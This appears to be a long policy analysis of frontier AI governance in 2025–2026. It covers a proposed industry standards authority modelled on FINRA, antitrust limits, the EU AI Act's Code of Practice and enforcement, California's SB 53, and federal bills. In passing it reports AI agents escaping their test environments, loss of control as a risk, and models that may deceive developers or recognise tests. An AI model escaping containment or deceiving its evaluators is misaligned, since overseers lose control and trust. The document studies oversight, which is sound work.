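The threshold is harder to get right. Hassabis wants the body to update it as capabilities advance. If it rises with the best models, a model that needed testing in 2026 could be exempt in 2028, even though it would be just as dangerous and far more people could afford to run it. A fixed threshold would avoid this but cover more developers every year, including many small ones.

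### How the White House plan stalled

The US government had already begun testing models. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Executive Order 14409 followed in early June, and its voluntary review had a 30-day limit, much like the one Hassabis later proposed. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules at almost the same time, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

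The government also used compulsion that month, imposing export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

A standards body with known tests would have told developers in advance what officials might object to, which helps explain why Hassabis's rivals welcomed the idea. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted outside testing and a single system led by the United States.

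Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House was reviewing it in July, according to Claims Journal's unnamed sources. On 4 August officials met the largest companies to discuss how the government would review models before launch, but SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported no plan to publish the details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Their complaint was fair, because a company cannot prepare for a review if only its larger rivals know the rules.

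The plan for a public body then stalled. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language summary of a report by The Information, a technology news site. It says the White House had drafted an executive order, but work stopped after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the idea. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

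### What is known about the planned authority

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a safety standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its work with the other two on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

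Much of the rest comes from people who spoke anonymously.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hassabis proposed a body like FINRA | Signed essay |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body | Public statement by OpenAI |
| The Treasury helped to design a regulator under the SEC | Anonymous sources; a White House official said only that it was considering several proposals |
| The White House drafted an order that lacked support | Anonymous sources |
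| The authority's name, tasks, timetable and possible leaders | Anonymous sources |
| Zuckerberg advised President Trump against a standards body | Press reports |

None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December 2026. The reported timetable runs into 2027, so the lack of an announcement does not mean they have dropped the plan.

In the meantime the White House arranged a looser agreement, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, accept outside assessments and have a board committee at each company review its progress. The government announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.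 In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open.

The accord did not create the planned authority, but it did create a task for the authority, because someone has to define what counts as an adequate outside assessment.

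### Four reported tasks

According to 李, the authority would set standards for pre-release testing, write rules for reporting accidents, turn the companies' earlier promises into defined practices, and certify auditors.

The companies had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some, but members of the working group worry that it lacks the resources to keep up. A second tester could help if it examined dangers that the center had no time for. But if both ran the same tests, a company could quote whichever result suited it.

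The authority might be able to help soonest with incident reporting. The long delay before Australia learned of the Medicare breach showed the need. A common rule could define an incident, specify whom the company must tell and set a deadline. It would cost little and would not require anyone to delay a product.

Defined practices would make old promises easier to check. In 2023, companies promised the White House to "work toward information sharing", which almost any company can claim to be doing. A defined practice would specify which findings they share, with whom, and within how many days.

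Certification of auditors is riskier. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and could gain from demand for accredited ones, but the question is a good one, because American accounting firms reviewed one another leniently before Enron. If AI companies hired the auditors and also funded the body that certified them, a strict auditor could lose work because companies stopped hiring it or because the body withdrew its certification.

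### Compared with FINRA

Hassabis's proposal copied a good deal of FINRA. The authority that the companies are reportedly planning has much less in common with it.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost every firm that trades securities for the public | Voluntary review, later a condition of US deployment | Undecided |
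| Public supervision | SEC approves rules, inspects its work and hears appeals | Federal oversight | None |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions, bans and expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for models that fail | Not set out |
| Funding | Member firms | Mostly industry | The AI companies |
| Board | People from outside the industry must outnumber its representatives | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives, in unstated numbers | Candidates under discussion |

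The planned authority's sanctions would be weak because an AI company could leave and go on selling its models. The chemical industry's code had the same weakness. By contrast, a broker expelled from FINRA loses the right to trade for the public. The AI authority could still embarrass a company by publishing its failures, if the companies allowed it to.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the planned authority is unlikely to get an equivalent. That may overrate FINRA, since both it and the SEC missed frauds. But SEC pressure did force FINRA's predecessor to make reforms that dealers had little reason to want.

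Like FINRA, the authority would take industry money, but FINRA collects it from more than 3,000 firms. If three companies funded the authority equally, each could remove a third of its budget by leaving. American accountants used their control over funding against their own oversight board in 2000. A long funding commitment, paid in advance, would weaken that threat.

Reported candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser include Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who led science policy in the Biden White House. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Commerce Department's testing center. Some of the candidates had not been approached. They know the subject well, but someone who helps to govern OpenAI could hardly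 judge its models neutrally. The authority could let such experts advise on tests but exclude them from decisions about particular companies.

### What it could do better than single companies

The authority would have some advantages over both a government agency and a set of separate frameworks. It could change a test without a statute or a formal rulemaking. With enough industry money, it could also match the companies' salaries, as the nuclear industry's institute did, and buy the computing power needed to test frontier models.

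A common minimum standard could matter more than either. The competitor clauses in all three companies' frameworks let one company use another's relaxed rule as an excuse to relax its own. If all three accepted the same tests and published the results, none could claim that the other two were skipping them.

The minimum might be low, though. If every founder has to agree to a rule, the least willing one decides how strict it is. Companies outside the authority could do even less, and the founders could cite them as a reason to relax their own standards. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Hassabis's original plan dealt with this by making the tests a condition of access to the American market, which only a government can do.

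### The design questions

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the proposal nine days after Hassabis published it. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi chief AI adviser at the US government's standards institute. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the three accept that a body like FINRA could be reasonable but identify five unresolved problems.

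The most familiar objection concerns *independence*. Critics compare industry funding to the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the securities they issued. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The comparison is imperfect, because a bank could take its business to another agency, while a single AI authority would have no rivals. It applies more strongly to certified auditors, who would compete for clients.

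*National security* creates problems that FINRA never had. A test might show that a model can hack into power stations, and publishing that finding would be dangerous. A body with early access to every leading model would also attract foreign spies. The authority could test models on the companies' own computers without holding copies, which would protect the models from theft but not the findings. If it kept too many findings secret, outsiders would again have to rely on what the companies say.

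*Legitimacy* would be hard to establish abroad and at home. Governments in Europe and Asia may not accept standards from an American body that American companies pay for. The public also worries about jobs, privacy and inequality, which tests for weapons and hacking do not cover. A body with a narrow remit does not have to solve those problems, but it should not imply that a model it certifies is safe in general.

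Limited access to models and a shortage of independent testers would restrict what the authority could learn. Companies now decide whether outsiders can test their models, and they grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. A voluntary authority would need a contract that guaranteed access, including to models that a company uses only internally. Most of the people who can do the testing already work for the companies.

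*Measurement* is the hardest of the five to solve with money. Models outgrow benchmarks, test results often lack uncertainty estimates, and a developer can change a model after certification. A government regulator would face the same problems, so they are a reason to distrust a simple pass or fail result, whoever issues it.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend separating three jobs from the start: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing equipment, and carrying out the evaluations. They say companies could pay for the equipment, but the definitions should be funded only from outside the industry. They most wanted to avoid having companies fund the standards, but the planned authority would reportedly write them with the companies' money.

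### The accounting alternative

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) sees a danger in public supervision too. Gadinis says the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the president. An authority under the SEC would therefore answer indirectly to the White House. Austin reports that Trump had threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. A supervisor with those views might not let the authority coordinate a slowdown, however good the evidence for one.

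Gadinis prefers the accountants' model. Professional accounting bodies created an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it themselves for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed, and in 2001 the accountants separated the board that wrote the standards from the industry that paid for it. Board members became full-time and gave up their ties to firms. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments but not standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards. An AI version would write requirements for safety procedures and have independent auditors check that companies followed them.

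This model could protect the authority from both its funders and the president. But the accountants took 28 years to make their board independent, and they did it because the SEC could withhold something they wanted. AI companies would need a similar reason, such as a government that accepted the authority's certificates only if its board were independent. Audits that check procedures have a poor record in the chemical industry, so the AI standards would have to cover how models behave as well as companies' paperwork.

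### Who might be shut out

Meta's opposition shows that AI companies have different interests. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Yet Meta signed the September accord, which has no enforcement, and Zuckerberg called it "a start". Meta may doubt that new regulation would help, but it also has a commercial reason to resist a body that three of its competitors designed.

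Smaller companies have a similar concern. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". George Stigler would have expected the largest companies to support rules that are harder for newcomers to meet.

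Exempting weaker models would protect most start-ups, as Hassabis intends. The burden would fall on a small company that builds one very strong model. Preparing for a review costs roughly the same whether a company has a million customers or a billion, so the small company would pay more per customer. A month's delay could also hurt it more if it has only one product.

Developers of *open-weight* models, which anybody can download and run, cannot change copies on other people's computers. They therefore cannot fix a weakness after release, watch for misuse or switch the model off, as a company that runs its model on its own servers can. A rule that required constant monitoring could exclude open models without mentioning them. But testing before release is more important for these models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

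None of this is capture yet, because the authority has written no rules. If it lowered a threshold just as a cheaper rival reached it, without new evidence of danger, that would be a strong sign of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The authority could make such abuse easier to detect by publishing its reasons for each threshold and letting excluded companies appeal to someone outside the industry.

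### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can usually agree on technical standards and share safety information. Agreeing to delay products or punish a rival is legally much riskier, even if they believe it protects the public.

In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court found a private enforcement scheme run by dress designers illegal. The designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and their guild inspected members' accounts, ran its own tribunals and imposed heavy fines. The court was not persuaded by their argument that they were only preventing unfair copying. Courts now examine many such arrangements case by case, but an AI authority that fined members or organised a boycott would take a similar risk.

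Safety is not an automatic defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous for the profession. AI companies that agreed to slow down would make a related argument, that racing leads to dangerous models. They might have better evidence than the engineers, but they could not count on a court to consider it.

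FINRA faces much less antitrust risk because Congress gave it a legal role and the SEC supervises it. The North Carolina dentists lost their case partly because no state official supervised their letters. The planned AI authority therefore lost much of its legal protection, as well as a source of power, when it lost its government overseer.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Their case is difficult because executives can support the same policy without agreeing to act on it, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not enough to sustain such a claim. If the companies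 signed a pact to delay models, future plaintiffs could use it as proof of an agreement.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work doesn't have to wait for one. Both could be right, because existing law probably lets companies agree on how to report an accident, but a joint pause would be much safer legally with a waiver.

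Congress has allowed limited exceptions to antitrust law before. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises, and officials used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. A 2004 law also reduces the antitrust damages that a standards body may have to pay from triple the loss to the actual loss. It covers bodies with open and balanced procedures and does not protect the companies that take part, so it would be little help to an authority that three rivals controlled.

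In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance can be quick and specific. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies told companies that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break the law. A similar statement could cover incident reports and shared tests for AI. But it would not bind courts or stop customers from suing, and a new administration could withdraw it.

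The September accord gives the companies some political cover by approving regular meetings to "establish standards and best practices". Austin compares this to a soft antitrust waiver but points out that the government can still threaten to prosecute coordination it dislikes. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into several of the signatories over possible harm to consumers.

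The authority could reduce the legal risk by avoiding joint punishments. It could test a model, publish the result and leave others to respond. An insurer might charge the developer more, a hospital might choose another supplier, and a government might refuse to buy the model, each for its own reasons. Those penalties would be weaker than a FINRA fine and would do little to stop a company determined to release a dangerous model, but the authority could start testing and publishing results without waiting for Congress.

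## Do voluntary codes keep up better when the law stands behind them?

The authority that American AI companies are planning would have no government backing. Europe has already tried *co-regulation*, in which industry helps write or apply detailed rules and a public authority can enforce them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets broad duties for companies that sell general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. California instead requires each large developer to write and follow its own safety framework.

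### How Europe wrote its code

Under *Article 56* (2024) of the European Union's AI Act, the code had to be ready by 2 May 2025. The drafters had a reason to meet that deadline, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, could impose common rules if there was still no adequate code by 2 August.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) lists three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final text on 10 July. The experts finished ten weeks after the first deadline and three weeks before the second.

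The European code came out 31 months after ChatGPT, while the ABA's Opinion 512 took 20 months. But the ABA's committee was explaining duties that lawyers already had, and most duties in the European code were new to the industry.

Two of the code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every developer of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few that build the most advanced ones. These developers must write a safety framework that covers at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. They can't drop one the way OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

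### What a signature changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported some 26 at the start, and the large developers it named are all still on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

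Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published, that it would not sign the code (Khayat, 2025, *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication*). It argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Campaigners, by contrast, had complained that big developers had too much influence over the drafting.

Meta still has to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can use the code to show compliance, and the Commission mainly checks whether they follow it. A company that has not signed must prove compliance some other way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The insurer of American nuclear operators gave them a similar choice about joining INPO.

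The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, must review the code at least every two years. At the recent pace of progress in hacking, two years is long enough for three big jumps in capability. The Office may update the code sooner or issue guidance in between.

Companies have to agree to each new version, though, and they may withdraw their signatures at any time. If the AI Office makes the code much stricter, some will probably leave, so the office has a reason to keep revisions mild. The original Act let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the European Union, which might have extended the code to companies like Meta. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, removed that power.

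### The first months of enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies have until 2027 to make models that were already on sale comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk and restrict a model's sale (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). A company with $5 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $150 million, which is 150 times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

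The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to do so, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about the summer's break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission's questions to developers include whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

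Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision could slip to January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, the Commission had not yet shown that it would penalise a frontier developer.

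The Commission may not have the authority to do so in these cases, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the companies could still have broken the rules by failing to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubted that the Act covers such research. If the experts are right, the code does not apply to the best-known cases of loss of control, a danger its drafters foresaw and covered in some detail. Revising the code more often would not help, because the exemption is in the Act.

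Staffing is another limit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the size of the evaluation unit when the powers began. INPO sent about 20 people to inspect a single nuclear site. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counts slightly more people working on AI safety. A report by Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

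### How California turned promises into duties

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's launch. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how it handles certain subjects, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of model weights and the dangers of using models internally. Suppose a company's framework says that outsiders will test every new model for biological-weapons skills before release. In 2025 the company could have skipped the test and faced only criticism. Now skipping it would break state law, and the attorney general could seek a fine.

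However, SB 53 lets each company decide what to promise. It does not set the level at which a danger becomes unacceptable or require any particular safeguard. A company may also weaken its framework without permission or advance notice, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking a promise, but not for withdrawing it the day before it would have applied.

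California has one advantage over the Commission, because SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from models a company uses only internally. The law may therefore apply to some conduct that the European research exemption protects.

### Does the law make promises vaguer?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. "We will pause training if a model passes this test" is easier to enforce than "we will take appropriate measures". Some evidence so far supports this concern.

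In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* to comply with the law. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law required. Keeping the two separate protects the voluntary policy's more ambitious goals, which lawyers might otherwise remove. But it also means California may be unable to penalise Anthropic for breaking that policy. Anthropic did put more in writing about hacking, which the compliance framework covers but for which the voluntary policy has no threshold.

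A dispute over OpenAI shows how ambiguous wording can help a company. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated High for hacking. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, Fortune reported. OpenAI had written the text before the law existed, so it had not chosen the wording to escape a fine. But other companies could learn from the episode that vague commitments are easier to defend.

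The timing suggests that the law was not the main cause of vague promises. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their clauses about competitors in February and April 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53. Stelling and colleagues found vague wording throughout the frameworks published by the end of 2025. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause eight weeks after the law took effect, but it blamed competition, and the promise was in its voluntary policy. A better test would have readers score each framework's versions from before and after the law against the same criteria, without knowing which version they were reading.

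Legislators could reduce the incentive by setting minimum contents, as the European code does with its four dangers. The yearly audits that Illinois requires may also help, because a company must know what a promise means before it can show an auditor that it kept it. But as in the chemical industry, auditors will have little to check if a company commits to almost nothing.

### Standards that came after their deadline

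The AI Act also has rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Technical standards are supposed to turn these rules into engineering practice. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), they adopted the first, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it became usable for this legal purpose on 14 October. That was more than 17 months after the deadline, and other standards, including those on risk management and cybersecurity, were still to come.

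The two bodies had already allowed a draft that did well in consultation to skip the final formal vote, leaving any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an "exceptional and temporary measure". Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI standards, describes heated disputes among the hundreds of experts involved, who had to balance the legal deadline against technical quality and broad agreement.

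The Commission was also late with its guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The guidance was due by 2 February 2026, and Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) describes this as the Commission's second missed deadline. The guidance was still a draft at the end of July, judging from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

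EU legislators then postponed the obligations. The amending law moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It took effect six days before the main rules were due to apply. In its preamble, legislators partly blamed the late standards. The delay is defensible, because companies would have struggled to comply with requirements that nobody had yet explained. But a law that depends on technical standards can move only as fast as the committees that write them.

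| European or Californian rule | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice published | July 2025 | 31 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 32 |
| SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 37 |
| Commission can enforce the duties | August 2026 | 44 |
| First harmonised standard usable | October 2026 | 46 |
| Main high-risk rules due to apply | December 2027 | 60 |
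| High-risk rules for regulated products due to apply | August 2028 | 68 |

Legislators did move quickly on the amending law. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later. It also tightened the Act with a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

### Can anyone standardise frontier AI?

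Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi titled a paper *Can We Standardise the Frontier of AI?* Europe's experience gives reasons to doubt that formal standards bodies can do so soon. The 13 experts took about nine months to write the Code of Practice, while CEN and CENELEC took more than three years to produce their first standard under the Act. The experts did not need national standards bodies to agree, and they could describe current good practice without claiming that the science was settled.

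Some parts of the work are easier to standardise than others. The new standard described in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) covers quality management, which is how a company documents, controls and maintains its systems. Such procedures can stay the same when models change. It is much harder to agree on a test that shows whether a model would deceive its developers, particularly if the model can recognise the test. If a committee spent three years on such a test, several new generations of models might have made it obsolete by the time it was finished.

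A formal standard could still cover the format of incident reports, the access outside testers get or the records companies keep, and leave the tests to a code that experts can revise more often. This division resembles Missouri's separation of rules from comments, and it would make companies easier to inspect.

### The proposals in Washington

Congress could replace the states' approach with a national one, and Anthropic and its chief executive have offered two versions. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

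Anthropic's bill would let evaluators work without a licence, while the FRONTIER Act would license auditors. Anthropic's bill would also require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order first. A court hearing protects companies from political interference, which is a reasonable concern after the government's disputes with AI companies in 2026. But it takes time, and the government would have to prove that the danger was imminent even though the company held most of the evidence.

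Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Dario Amodei's plan, published in November, goes further. Besides a compulsory wait before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one, it calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Because the plan covers training as well as release, it could apply to internal work that the AI Act may exempt. Evaluators inside a company might also notice a problem before the victim does.

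David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic does have an interest in the rules its competitors face, and a large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new one. The proposed wait fits the charge less well, because it would apply first to whoever had the strongest model, and rivals could use the time to catch up. Carpenter and Moss's test would also require evidence that Anthropic intended to shut competitors out and that the public would lose as a result.

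Sacks and the safety advocates were criticising different texts, but both complaints could be true of a single law. Its paperwork could be expensive enough to discourage a start-up while its standards were too low to change what a leading company does. Congress could limit the first problem by exempting developers of weaker models, and the second by letting the government stop a dangerous model without waiting for a trial.

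What Congress decides about state law will affect the length of any gap in enforcement. In Europe, the Commission had to wait a year after the duties began before it could enforce them. If a federal law cancelled California's rules on the day it passed, there could be a similar gap for American developers while the government hired evaluators and wrote procedures. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal evaluators were ready.
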